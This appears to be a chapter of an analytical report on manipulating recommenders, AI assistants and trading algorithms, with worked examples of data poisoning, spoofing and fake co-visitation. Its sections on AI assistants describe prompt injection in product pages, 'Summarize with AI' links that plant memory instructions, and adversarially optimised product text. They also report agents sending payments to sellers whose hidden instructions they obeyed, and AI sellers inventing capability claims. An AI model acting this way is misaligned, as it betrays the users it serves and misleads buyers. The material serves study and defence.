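Fedorova and colleagues also tested the idea on a learned system. They trained a recommender based on a small language model on the records of 85,238 users of Goodreads, a site where readers list and rate books. They then altered the records to simulate 80% of the users who favoured the most popular books joining a campaign for ten lesser-known authors. Given four books, the model had to pick two for each reader. Fifteen test readers had shelved Matthew Crow's book, and the campaign raised the number for whom the model picked it from one to all 15. Overall accuracy barely changed. Few real campaigns could recruit 80% of a site's mainstream readers, and the researchers did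 not test a smaller share.

Much smaller groups may be enough when the target is obscure. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated fans who reordered their playlists to promote a song. De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, report that fans in this simulation who controlled as little as 0.01% of the training data could make an underrepresented artist much more visible. This is better evidence than the Goodreads test that a learned recommender can be sensitive to small changes in its training data.

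De Toni and colleagues studied how a hostile group could exploit a proposed safety filter that hides videos a user is likely to mark "Not Interested". The filter adjusts its strictness until the average share of unwanted videos in people's feeds falls below a set limit. If the limit is 1%, and 1% of users mark half of the videos they see, those users alone add 0.5 percentage points to the average. The filter must then become stricter until everyone else adds no more than about 0.5 points, so it hides many harmless videos and replaces them with ones that people have already watched.

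The researchers tried this on records from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. A group of about 40 users, 1% of the total, reduced a standard measure of recommendation quality for everyone else by up to 20%. This was the worst case, in which the group knew the filter's hidden risk scores and marked the videos rated safest. A group one-fifth that size lowered quality by about 10% when it marked videos by hidden score, and by about 2% when it marked the most-liked videos, which any user could identify.

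A small group could have this effect because Kuaishou's users mark only about 0.002% of videos as "Not Interested". But the group could not suppress a chosen subject. Marking every video with a particular tag reduced that tag's exposure no more than marking the same number of videos at random.

The recommender in this experiment was a learned model, but the researchers did not retrain it. The group changed only the filter's threshold, which the system calculates from an average of user feedback. The damage occurred because that average gave a few extreme users too much weight, so the result does not prove that the underlying model was brittle.

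The Goodreads and Kuaishou groups both consist of real people who use a platform's ordinary features to send signals that misrepresent their tastes. If insincere signals alone count as manipulation, the readers who support neglected authors are manipulators too.

A better dividing line may be whether the campaign misleads others about how many people support it. Forty readers who promote a book exaggerate how much they like it, but there are 40 of them, and anyone can read their appeal. An agency with 400 accounts makes one client look like 400 people. Hired crowds are harder to classify because the number of people is accurate, but nobody else can see that their enthusiasm was paid for. De Toni and colleagues cite prices of $0.80 to $3 for engagement from 100 real users.

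However, a campaign can do harm without using fake accounts. The group in the Kuaishou experiment could announce its plan, use one account per person and still spoil the recommendations of thousands of others. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of intentional manipulation, including coordinated activity, and does not limit this duty to fake accounts. To permit the readers' campaign and stop the hostile one, a platform has to consider how each campaign affects other users as well as who took part.

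## What do controlled attacks on recommendation models show?

Researchers who run their own recommender can measure the effect of false signals by comparing its results with and without them. Most of these researchers attack collaborative filtering, a family of methods that recommend what similar users liked. A user-based version finds people whose past ratings resemble a customer's and suggests what they enjoyed. An item-based version finds items that attract the same people and produces lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed".

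### A worked example

Six people use an imaginary film site. A 1 means that the person has watched the film.

| User | Film A | Film B | Film C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cara | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Eva | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Finn | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The site measures how similar two films are by cosine similarity, which Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attribute to Amazon's published method:

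similarity = (people who watched both) / √(viewers of one film × viewers of the other)

Films A and B each have four viewers, two of them in common, so their similarity is 2 / √(4 × 4) = 0.5. Films A and C have no viewers in common, so their similarity is 0. The site therefore recommends B to Cara and Dan, who have watched only A.

The owner of film C creates two fake profiles that each watch A and C. Film A now has six viewers and C has three, so their similarity rises to 2 / √(6 × 3) ≈ 0.47. The similarity of A and B falls to 2 / √(6 × 4) ≈ 0.41. The system now recommends C to Cara and Dan, although no real person has watched both A and C.

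B and C each share two viewers with A at this point, and C ranks higher because it has fewer viewers overall. The formula divides by popularity so that a hit film doesn't appear next to everything, but this also helps obscure items. YouTube's published method left out videos with very few views. If the film site required four views, C would need three fakes rather than two to get onto the list.

### Hand-made fake profiles

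Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, used about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site that their research group runs. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users, each of whom gave the top rating of 5 to 22 chosen films and an ordinary rating to every other film.

In the cruder version of the attack, the attacker chose the ordinary-looking ratings at random around the site's overall average, while in the better version they were random around each film's own average. MovieLens showed those film averages to its users, so the attacker did not need to see anyone's individual ratings.

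The better version of the attack used 100 fake users, equal to 1.3% of the number of real users. Against a user-based recommender, it raised the predicted ratings of the chosen films by an average of 1.3 stars, and the average number of those films in a user's top 40 rose from 0.57 to more than ten. Against an item-based recommender, the same fake users raised predicted ratings by only 0.47 stars, and the average number of chosen films in a user's top 40 stayed below one.

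The formulas suggest why. The user-based recommender predicts a rating from the 20 most similar users who have rated the film. One of the chosen films had only eight real ratings, so at least 12 of any 20 such users had to be fakes. The item-based recommender takes a weighted average of the customer's own ratings of similar films. If she gave those films 3 and 4 stars, the prediction lies between 3 and 4. The fakes can change which films count as similar, but their ratings aren't included in her average. The site in the worked example has no such protection, because it ranks films by similarity alone.

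Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer item-based recommenders. They also found that attacks could backfire. When 100 of the cruder fake users gave the targeted films the lowest rating, the item-based recommender listed those films more than three times as often, and Lam and Riedl were unsure why.

None of the attacks increased the recommender's average prediction error by more than 0.023 stars, so an operator who watched only that number might have missed them. But the researchers acknowledged that an operator could easily have spotted users who had rated thousands of films. They also searched MovieLens itself for signs that anyone was promoting new films this way and found none.

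### Attacks computed by optimisation

In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) computed the fake ratings that would most damage matrix factorisation, a learned model that gives every user and every film a list of numbers called an embedding. The model predicts a rating by multiplying the user's and the film's numbers term by term and adding the results. For example, a user with (2, 0.5) and a film with (1.5, 1) give a predicted rating of 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5.

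Training adjusts the numbers to reproduce the known ratings as closely as possible. It fits a film's numbers to all of that film's ratings, so fake ratings pull them away from the values that the real ratings alone would give.

The attack begins with random fake ratings and trains the model on the real and fake data together. It then calculates how much a small change in each fake rating would serve the attacker's goal, such as a higher predicted rating for one film. Mathematicians call this set of sensitivities the gradient. The program moves the ratings in the direction that helps:

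new fake ratings = old fake ratings + step size × gradient of the goal

It trims any rating that falls outside the permitted scale, retrains the model and repeats the process until the fake ratings settle.

The attacker in this experiment knows all the real ratings, the algorithm and its settings. The tests used MovieLens data from 138,000 users and varied the percentage of fake users. Fake ratings computed from this knowledge served the attacker's goals better than random ones.

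In the basic version of the attack, each fake user rated films picked at random, and a standard statistical test could tell the fakes from real users. A second version kept the fakes close to the average behaviour of real users. It was slightly less effective, but the same test no longer detected it. However, the test compared only which films people had rated. A platform's fraud team could also check when accounts were created and where they logged in from.

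### Fake visits to real websites

Yang and colleagues attacked the live "also viewed" lists on eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, and the "Up Next" list on YouTube. Their program opened the page of an item they wanted to promote and then the page of another item, so that the site would record that someone had visited both. The program ran on a single server, which disguised its location with a virtual private network that cost about $10 a month.

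On YouTube, the program made about 2,400 such double visits every 12 hours and played each video for around three minutes. After three weeks, each of the 20 promoted videos appeared beside more than 200 others on average. Those 200 had more than 600,000 views in total, about 3,000 each. The researchers avoided very popular videos because these would have needed more visits than their computer could make.

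The effect was smaller on Yelp and LinkedIn. A promoted restaurant on Yelp got onto the recommendation lists of more than 20 other restaurants, and a promoted person on LinkedIn rose about 15 places on other people's lists. The attack needed few accounts. The researchers registered ten fake accounts on eBay, because it gave much more weight to visits by registered users, and used five real accounts on LinkedIn.

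The researchers could see each site's recommendation lists and YouTube's view counts. In a simulation, an attacker who saw only the lists had almost a third of the effect of an attacker who knew the complete record of visits.

These tests show that outsiders could change live recommendations with few resources, but they provide little evidence about learned models. Google had described YouTube's method, which applied a hand-written formula to visit counts. Yang and colleagues suspected from the titles of eBay's and Amazon's lists that those sites used a similar method. Google had also described a newer YouTube recommender based on deep learning, but the researchers did not know whether their attack would work on it. They also did not measure whether anyone clicked on the promoted items.

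### Attacks on newer models

Some recent recommenders use a language model. The software writes out a customer's past choices as a list of titles, oldest first, and the model predicts the next one. An attacker can therefore try to influence the model by rewriting an item's title, as well as by adding fake customers.

In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods. Their attacker does not know which model the platform uses or how its instructions are worded, but can see 20% of the customer records and request a limited number of recommendations.

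The attack first reconstructs the platform's instructions. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, proposes several versions, and the program keeps the ones that best predict customers' choices, then combines and alters them until the results stop improving. The attacker then trains a small model to imitate the platform's larger one and uses the small model to plan the fake histories, which mix the promoted items with popular ones. GPT-4o also rewrites the promoted items' titles in the style of popular titles, while staying close to their original meaning.

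In one study, researchers tried to promote the five least popular items in each of three datasets by adding fake customers equal to 2% of the number of real ones. On Amazon beauty products, the rate at which promoted items reached a customer's top ten rose almost fourfold, from 0.0105% to 0.0405%, and the paper refers to "critical security risks". But if the rates are shares of the 40,226 customers, roughly 800 fake accounts raised the number who would see a promoted item from about four to about 16.

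On books from Goodreads, none of the promoted items reached anyone's top ten, even after the attack. In the top 50, the attack did no better than an older method that inserts punctuation into titles. The platform's model was learned from data, but the new titles and fake histories changed its output only very slightly. No fraud detector screened the fake customers in this comparison.

In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) achieved more with fewer fakes against other types of learned model, namely matrix factorisation and two autoencoders. Autoencoders are neural networks that compress a customer's history and then rebuild it to predict what is missing.

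The attack promotes an item indirectly. Suppose a publisher wants to sell an obscure cookbook to people who read crime novels. The model would normally recommend it to few of them, so the attacker picks a crime novel that is easier to promote to them. The attacker's fake customers choose both books, the novel rises in the recommendations, and the model learns to associate the cookbook with it.

In a test on Amazon book data, researchers added fake customers equal to 0.1% of the real ones. The promoted book then appeared in the top 20 recommendations for 1.14% of the real customers they checked. With half as many fakes, the figure was 0.38%. The closest rival method got the book into nobody's top 20 in either test. These results show that a learned model can be sensitive to a small amount of false data, although almost 99% of the customers checked still would not see the book.

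The indirect method leaves a trace because the same two books keep appearing together in the fake histories. Mao and colleagues tested simple statistical detectors for this pattern. They also tried a version in which only some of the fake histories contain both books, and the attack kept part of its effect.

### Would the attacks work on a real platform?

*Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) calls existing attack methods "still far from practical", partly because they neglect to hide the fake customers. It proposes giving each fake customer written reviews that explain the ratings, since some modern recommenders also use review text.

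One problem with these experiments is the data. Researchers have used MovieLens for more than 20 years, and one version that Mao and colleagues used has only about 6,000 users, so 0.05% is three accounts. Zhao and colleagues removed customers and items with fewer than five interactions, which excludes the newest products. Mao and colleagues reply that Amazon and the games shop Steam have published some of their real data, which an attacker could also use. They present their results as evidence that the attack could be practical, because it needs so few accounts.

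It is also unclear how to scale the number of fakes to a larger site. If a million people joined the film site in the worked example and watched none of its three films, the similarities would stay the same and two fakes would still be enough. The number of fakes needed on such a site depends on how many real viewers the films have, not on the size of the site. A quoted percentage could therefore greatly exaggerate the number of accounts needed on a large platform. This may not hold for learned models, which fit all the data at once.

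Critics also object that these studies assume the attacker knows too much. Li and colleagues assumed complete knowledge because a security test should cover the worst case and an insider could leak the details. More recent attacks need only a sample of the data and a copy of the model. But *Spattack* (2025), a paper on recommenders whose data stays on users' devices, argues that even access to a large part of the records is often unrealistic. *The Like Trap* (2026) addresses the related worry that researchers attack systems nobody uses by targeting a method of ranking posts by similarity and likes that Pinterest and Twitter have described publicly.

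Most of the experiments lack the fraud teams that real platforms have. Mao and colleagues say they did not test their attack against everything a platform does to stop abuse. The best evidence that attacks can work despite real defences comes from the live tests by Yang and colleagues, which five companies failed to stop. However, none of the five asked visitors to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block bots. The tests were also almost a decade ago, and platforms may have better defences now.

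In most of the experiments, researchers train a model once on the poisoned data and measure the result immediately. Real platforms keep retraining their models. An attacker needs this retraining, because fake records don't affect a learned model until it trains on them, but later training on real customers' choices could weaken the effect. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the lists took one to two days to change. The program kept making visits for the full three weeks, so the results don't show how long the promoted items would have stayed on the lists after the visits stopped.

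Finally, accounts cost money. Mao and colleagues point out that on a platform with a million users, fake accounts equal to 1% of users would number 10,000, compared with 500 at 0.05%. Using the accounts can add to the cost. Yang and colleagues left out lists based on purchases because attacking them would have required buying the products. In the attack on Amazon beauty products, 800 fake customers with about nine reviews each would need some 7,000 reviews. At even $1 per review, a seller would pay $7,000 to reach about a dozen more customers.

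## Can sellers manipulate what AI assistants recommend?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT often reads about products on the web before recommending one, so a seller who changes the text it reads may change the recommendation. The seller can do this without creating hundreds of fake customers or waiting for the operator to retrain the model. The language model inside the assistant is a learned system, so these cases are better evidence about brittleness than most of the schemes on shopping and streaming sites.

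### How an assistant arrives at a recommendation

When someone asks an AI assistant for the best office lamp, the assistant turns the question into one or more web searches, and a search engine returns a list of pages with a short extract from each. The assistant opens some of the pages or uses the extracts alone. Its language model then writes an answer from this text, usually with links to the sources. Deep-research agents, which write long reports, run many searches for a single question (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*). Many assistants also have a memory, a list of saved facts about the user that they consult in later conversations.

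A seller can rewrite its own pages and listings to suit the AI model, or post praise on a forum that anyone can join. It can also hide instructions to the model in a page, or in a link that opens the assistant when a user clicks it. It normally cannot alter the model or the user's question, and it can influence the search engine only indirectly.

### Rewriting pages to suit the model

Search engine optimisation means designing web pages to rank higher in search results. The equivalent for AI answers is generative engine optimisation, a term from *GEO* (2023) by Aggarwal and colleagues. They tested several ways of rewriting a page and measured how visible it became in the answers. The best methods raised visibility by up to 40%, and adding quotations, statistics and citations worked particularly well. These changes can also make a page more useful to people, so it is not necessarily a mistake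 for a model to favour them.

In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (2024), Kumar and Lakkaraju added a row of asterisks to a product's information and used a program to alter it step by step, keeping the changes that made a language model more likely to list that product first. The finished text would not persuade a human reader, but it greatly increased the product's chance of being listed first. This is close to an adversarial example, and it is better evidence that the model is brittle than a higher ranking for a page with added statistics would be. However, the experiment used open models such as Llama-2, whose inner workings anyone can inspect. For closed models, the paper relies on earlier research in which text made by the same kind of program also affected GPT-4.

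Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, tested newer assistants on real web pages. They invented 80 brands and published six versions of one product for each. All six had the same specifications and almost the same price, but five had descriptions and customer reviews rewritten by different methods. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to open the six pages and rank the products. If the wording made no difference, each version would come first about 17% of the time.

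A method called CORE adds text to a product description, checks how a model ranks the product and revises the text until the ranking improves. The CORE version came first for 76% of brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini. CORE also used ChatGPT's rankings in the final rounds of revision, which may have inflated its ChatGPT result. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same text directly instead of opening the pages, ranked the CORE version last on average and most often chose the original.

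A real seller would probably do less well. The researchers gave the assistants links to all six pages, so no page had to rank in search results to be considered. When ChatGPT received only a link to the brand's page and had to find the products from there, CORE's share of first places fell from 76% to 46%. Link order also mattered. With equal prices, CORE won 94% of the time on ChatGPT when its link came first and 74% when it came last. On Gemini, it won 83% of the time when the links were in random order but less than 30% in either fixed order, a drop that seems too large for position alone to explain.

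CORE also differs from ordinary marketing because it rewrote reviews. An honest seller can rewrite a product description but not customers' opinions, so part of CORE's success may have come from what would be fake reviews in a real shop.

An automatic check for unsupported numbers flagged one of CORE's 80 descriptions. It flagged all 80 from the method that adds statistics, including one with an unsupported claim of an "18% improvement in heat retention". The instructions for that method allow hypothetical data.

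The six products in this experiment were identical, so the model could not harm a customer by preferring the best-written page. To show that a model is brittle, researchers need a case in which the wording makes it choose a worse product.

### What happens when an AI agent does the shopping

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built an imitation online shop in which an AI agent chose one of eight products (*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, 2025). They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now superseded. A second model, instructed not to invent features, rewrote one product's description to appeal to the agent. This raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. The change was not statistically significant in three-quarters of the tests, but in one test the share rose by 23.6 points.

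The researchers also varied prices, ratings and positions at random and fitted a formula to the agents' choices. The formula gives each product *j* a score, U_j, and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of choosing product j = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k), summed over all eight products k

For GPT-4.1, each extra star of average rating added 8.3 to a product's score, so a tenth of a star added 0.83, which multiplies the odds of being chosen by about 2.3. A product that the agent had chosen 10% of the time would then be chosen about 20% of the time, a larger gain than the average rewritten description would give it. Sellers who buy five-star reviews to sway human shoppers may therefore sway AI agents as well.

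A seller could also benefit from gaming the shop's ranking. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as it was to choose the same product in the bottom right corner. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) let all the sellers compete by rewriting their descriptions, whereas *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* let only one seller do so at a time. The goods were real software tools that fetch data from Amazon or Instagram, ten for each site. The researchers first ran every tool on 360 questions, such as the price of a particular product, to see which it could answer. The best Amazon tool answered 92% of them and four tools answered none. An AI agent then rewrote each tool's description over many rounds, instructed only to get its tool selected more often. The buyers were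 two current coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which saw only the descriptions.

All five models the researchers used as sellers added claims about data that their tools usually failed to return. With four of them, the buyers still chose capable tools and answered about as many questions as before. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied one another's wording until the descriptions no longer distinguished good tools from useless ones, and the buyers started choosing by position in the list. Their success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where a random choice would have achieved 28%, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

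The wording did lead buyers to worse products in this case, but that is weak evidence that the buying models were brittle. The researchers had hidden the sellers' names, past sales and technical details, so a human buyer would have had no better way to choose between ten similar descriptions. In a real shop, a record of which tools had worked might have protected customers.

Sellers can exploit some agents without writing anything false. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents asked businesses' agents for offers. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave the fastest business an advantage of 10 to 30 times over slower ones. In some tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o accepted the first offer every time. A business could therefore gain more by replying quickly than by lowering its prices.

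### Praise planted on forums

A forum post can seem more independent than a seller's own website, and search engines already send assistants to popular forums. Reddit, a large discussion site, was the domain that Google's AI Overviews cited most between August 2024 and June 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*. (AI Overviews are the summaries that Google shows with its search results.)

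Zhang and colleagues put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open deep-research agents. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved accept public contributions, and the same few pages kept appearing for different questions on a topic. A seller's comment on one of these pages may therefore reach many people who ask about the topic, so the seller doesn't need to predict their exact questions.

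To test this without misleading real readers, the researchers altered search results before the agents received them. In one example, they added a 12-word recommendation of an invented restaurant to the extract from a Reddit thread about food in Austin, Texas. The agent's report called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the thread.

Across the topics, the altered page reached the agent in 57% to 76% of runs. When it did, 38% to 51% of the reports named the product or business that the text promoted. Multiplying the two low figures and the two high figures suggests that roughly 22% to 39% of all reports named it. The paper's summary describes the 38% to 51% as the share of reports that cited the planted text. In a separate test on 460 questions about health supplements, planting text on one page led agents to recommend a made-up compound 10% of the time.

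Zhang and colleagues chose the pages after watching which ones the agents retrieved. Anyone can do that with an open agent, but it is harder with a commercial one. The researchers could not fully test OpenAI's or Google's research agents without posting false information on the live web, but they found that 12% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research pointed to pages the public can edit.

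Planted praise can mislead people as well as models, but agents may give a single comment more weight than people would. Zhang told 404 Media, a technology news site, that language models treat a random Reddit comment and an article on a government website almost the same. His experiment had no human readers for comparison, so it doesn't show how many people would have discounted the comment.

Companies are reportedly using the method already. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental treatments, had banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said companies selling these products were posting there covertly to influence AI answers. They were also worried about the treatments' safety and sourcing, according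 to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search*.

The moderators later described a suspected case, in which a user posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app and asked for advice about cholesterol. After other accounts replied, the user edited the post to add a link to the app, supposedly because people kept asking for it. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, a moderator alleges that the app's creators wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments. The moderators deleted the thread. This is evidence of covert advertising on Reddit, but not evidence that any assistant repeated it.

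The same article names a firm, RedRover, that advertises Reddit placements as a way to change AI search results. The advertising is not evidence that the service works. Reddit told 404 Media that it has long experience removing inauthentic content and that such campaigns can backfire when users notice them.

### Hidden instructions and planted memories

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is meant to read as text. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in that material for the model to follow as an instruction. A product page might contain a passage that looks like a command from the shop's operator to choose that product.

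Bansal and colleagues tested hidden instructions in their simulated market, along with fake awards, invented customer reviews and false warnings about competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent all their payments to the business with hidden instructions in its description. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the two small models. A customer gains nothing when an agent obeys a seller's hidden command, so these results are good evidence that the models that did so are brittle. But the researchers wrote their passages in advance. A seller who kept revising the text after each failure, as CORE does, might have more success against the stronger models.

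The hidden instruction can also be in a link. Microsoft (2026) found companies putting such instructions in website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in, both to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this to its memory, it may favour the company in conversations weeks later, when the user has forgotten about the button.

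Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different such requests from 31 companies. All were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools whose makers promote them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs".

Microsoft disclosed these figures itself, and they count attempts. It does not report how many people clicked the links or how many assistants saved the instruction. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviour no longer occurred in its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft also sells security software that can search for such links.

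An assistant may save the instruction without misreading anything, because the request arrives in the box where the user normally types, and people do ask assistants to remember their preferences. The fault is partly in the ordinary software around the model, which lets a website enter text as if the user had typed it. Asking the user to confirm each new memory would help even if the model stayed the same.

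### How this differs from search engine spam

Much of this resembles older forms of manipulation. Website owners have long stuffed pages with popular search terms and posted links on forums to climb the search results. Assistants that search the web still depend on those results, so the same methods may also help a page reach the model. Microsoft compares planted memories with adware, unwanted software that keeps showing advertisements.

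A conventional search engine shows the user a list of competing pages, whereas an assistant may combine them into a single recommendation. The user can often follow a link to the source, but may not learn from the answer that the praise came from one anonymous comment. If the recommendation comes from a planted memory, there may be no source to check, although many assistants let users view and delete what they have saved.

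A seller can also give a language model direct instructions, which would have no effect on a search engine that ranks pages only by their words and links. Sellers no longer need people to write the text, either. In *Toolflation*, the AI sellers began to exaggerate without being asked, so a company could mislead customers' agents without planning to.

### Do the recommendations lead to purchases?

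None of these studies measured what real customers bought. Kong and colleagues used invented brands, and Allouah and colleagues simulated purchases. Marketers claim that optimising for AI answers has increased their clients' profits, but Zhang and colleagues describe such reports as anecdotal.

The effect of manipulated recommendations on sales is harder to study than the effect of fake reviews on Amazon, where researchers could follow each product's public sales rank. An assistant's answers are private and can vary between users, so outsiders cannot see who received a manipulated recommendation. The companies that run the assistants could compare users who received one with similar users who did not, if they also knew what each group bought.

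Even successful manipulation may produce few sales. Suppose 10,000 people ask about a type of product and 30% of the answers mention the promoted brand. If 1% of the people who see the name buy the product, the seller gains 30 sales. If only 0.01% do, it will probably gain none. People can still compare prices, read other reviews or decide not to buy. An agent with permission to pay can complete the purchase before a person does any of this. In the market that Bansal and colleagues simulated, the agents that followed hidden instructions sent the money.

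## How do traders exploit the reactions of trading algorithms?

A trading algorithm commits money before a person can object, and it reacts to orders that anyone can place. A trader who can predict the reaction can trigger it, either with real trades or with orders they plan to cancel, and trade against it within minutes.

### Timber Hill's program in Oslo

For most of each trading day, Timber Hill's program kept buy and sell orders in three little-traded shares on the Oslo exchange: Hafslund B, Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Odfjell B. The Supreme Court of Norway describes in its judgment how Larsen and Veiby used the program's reactions.

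The trader began with a fairly large purchase at the program's normal selling price. The program then raised its buying and selling prices, and he learned from the trade confirmation that Timber Hill was on the other side. He then bought a few shares at the new price. The program cancelled the rest of its offer and posted new orders at still higher prices. He repeated the small purchases until the program's buying price was well above what he had paid for his first shares, then sold everything back to it. The program lowered its prices as it bought, so he received less for the last shares he sold than for the first. The method also worked in reverse, starting with a large sale followed by several small ones.

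In the made-up example below, the program moves both prices by 0.10 kroner after every trade, whatever its size.

| Trader's action | Program's buying price afterwards | Program's selling price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 49.80 | 50.20 |
| Buys 1,000 shares at 50.20 | 49.90 | 50.30 |
| Buys 10 shares nine times, at 50.30 to 51.10 | 50.80 | 51.20 |
| Sells 500 shares at 50.80 | 50.70 | 51.10 |
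| Sells 500 shares at 50.70 | 50.60 | 51.00 |
| Sells 90 shares at 50.60 | 50.50 | 50.90 |

The trader pays 54,763 kroner for 1,090 shares and sells them for 55,304, a profit of 541 kroner. The nine purchases worth only 4,563 kroner in total raise the program's buying price by 0.90 kroner. If the program had moved its prices in proportion to the size of each trade, at 0.10 kroner per 1,000 shares, those purchases would have raised them by less than 0.01 kroner, and the trader would have lost money on the spread.

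The judgment does not name the two men, but police estimates in Finextra's *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices* indicate that Veiby made the larger gain. He faced 42 counts and Larsen 30, so their gains before brokers' fees averaged about 5,800 and 5,200 kroner per count. The police counted more than 2,200 transactions in all.

The method worked only in shares with few other buyers and sellers. The traders usually had to finish within a few minutes, before someone else's order disturbed the pattern. On 14 March 2008 the price of Odfjell B swung so much that the exchange halted trading in the stock. Timber Hill later stopped changing its prices after every trade.

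Larsen claimed to have found other weak programs. He told the Financial Times in 2012 that the bank UBS had recently forgotten to set a minimum price on one of its algorithms, which let him buy some shares cheaply. He said that UBS phoned to ask him to reverse the trade and that he refused.

### How spoofing works

Larsen and Veiby had to buy shares to move the price. A spoofer tries to move it with orders that never trade.

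Suppose a market maker's algorithm has placed the only orders for a stock, to buy 300 shares at 49.90 kroner and to sell 300 at 50.10. The imbalance between them is 0. A spoofer now places an order to sell 1,200 shares at 50.30. She doesn't want to sell them, and nobody is likely to buy them while cheaper shares are on offer. The imbalance falls to (300 − 1,500) / (300 + 1,500), or about −0.67.

The algorithm treats a negative imbalance as a sign that the price will fall. If it adjusts its buying and selling prices by 0.30 kroner times the imbalance, they drop by 0.20 kroner, to 49.70 and 49.90. The spoofer buys 200 shares at 49.90 and cancels her false order. Once the algorithm has replaced the shares it sold, the imbalance is 0 again and its prices return to 49.90 and 50.10.

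The spoofer can't profit yet, because the algorithm would pay her only 49.90. She therefore repeats the trick in the other direction, with a false order to buy 1,200 shares at 49.70. This raises the imbalance to +0.67 and the algorithm's buying price to 50.10, and she sells her 200 shares to the algorithm. She has made 40 kroner on a round trip that would have cost her 40 kroner without the false orders.

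An algorithm can react to the imbalance and still be well designed. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, note that many studies have used the imbalance at the best prices to predict the next price move. The prediction works because most large orders reflect a real wish to trade. A hand-written rule and a learned model could both rely on this pattern, and a spoofer could exploit either.

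A false order at the best price has a strong effect on the simplest measure of imbalance, but another trader may accept it before the spoofer can cancel. Fabre and Challet explain that spoofers therefore usually place their orders further from the best price. An algorithm that uses only the best prices will not detect those orders, but many measures of imbalance cover more of the book. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020), for example, models how price moves depend on orders at several price levels and fits the model to data from TMX, a Canadian exchange group. Fabre and Challet cite an earlier model in which orders further from the best price did not always count for less.

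They trained a neural network to estimate the effect of an order's size and position on prices at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The inputs add up recent orders, giving each one a weight:

weight = size × exp(−β × age) × exp(−η × distance from the middle price)

With β at 10 per second, an order placed a tenth of a second ago counts for about 37% of its original weight. The network receives sums with several values of β and η and learns how to combine them to predict the price one second later. The researchers then calculated whether a spoofer could expect to profit from each order's effect on that prediction. They found that 31% of large orders "could spoof the market", meaning that, if the model is right, orders of that size in that position could have moved the price enough for a spoofer to profit. The figure is not an estimate of how many orders were actually spoofs.

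### Michael Coscia's decoy orders

Michael Coscia, a futures trader from New Jersey, automated the method. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as copper, at a set price on a later date. The *Notice of Disciplinary Action* from CME Group, which runs the Chicago futures exchanges, places his trading there between 15 August and 18 October 2011.

Michael Coscia used two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, according to midpage's *United States v. Michael Coscia*. They placed a small order that he wanted filled and large orders on the opposite side that he did not want filled. In an example from the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission's (CFTC) order against him, the small order was to sell 17 contracts, and large buy orders gave the impression of strong demand. As soon as the 17 contracts had sold, the program cancelled the large orders and did the reverse,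 placing a small buy order and large sell orders at progressively lower prices.

The software's designer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and help "pump the market", according to *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* (2017), a summary by the law firm Willkie. The program cancelled the large orders within milliseconds if a set time passed, if the small order traded or if someone began to accept one of the large ones. In about ten weeks, it placed more than 450,000 large orders and made about $1.4 million.

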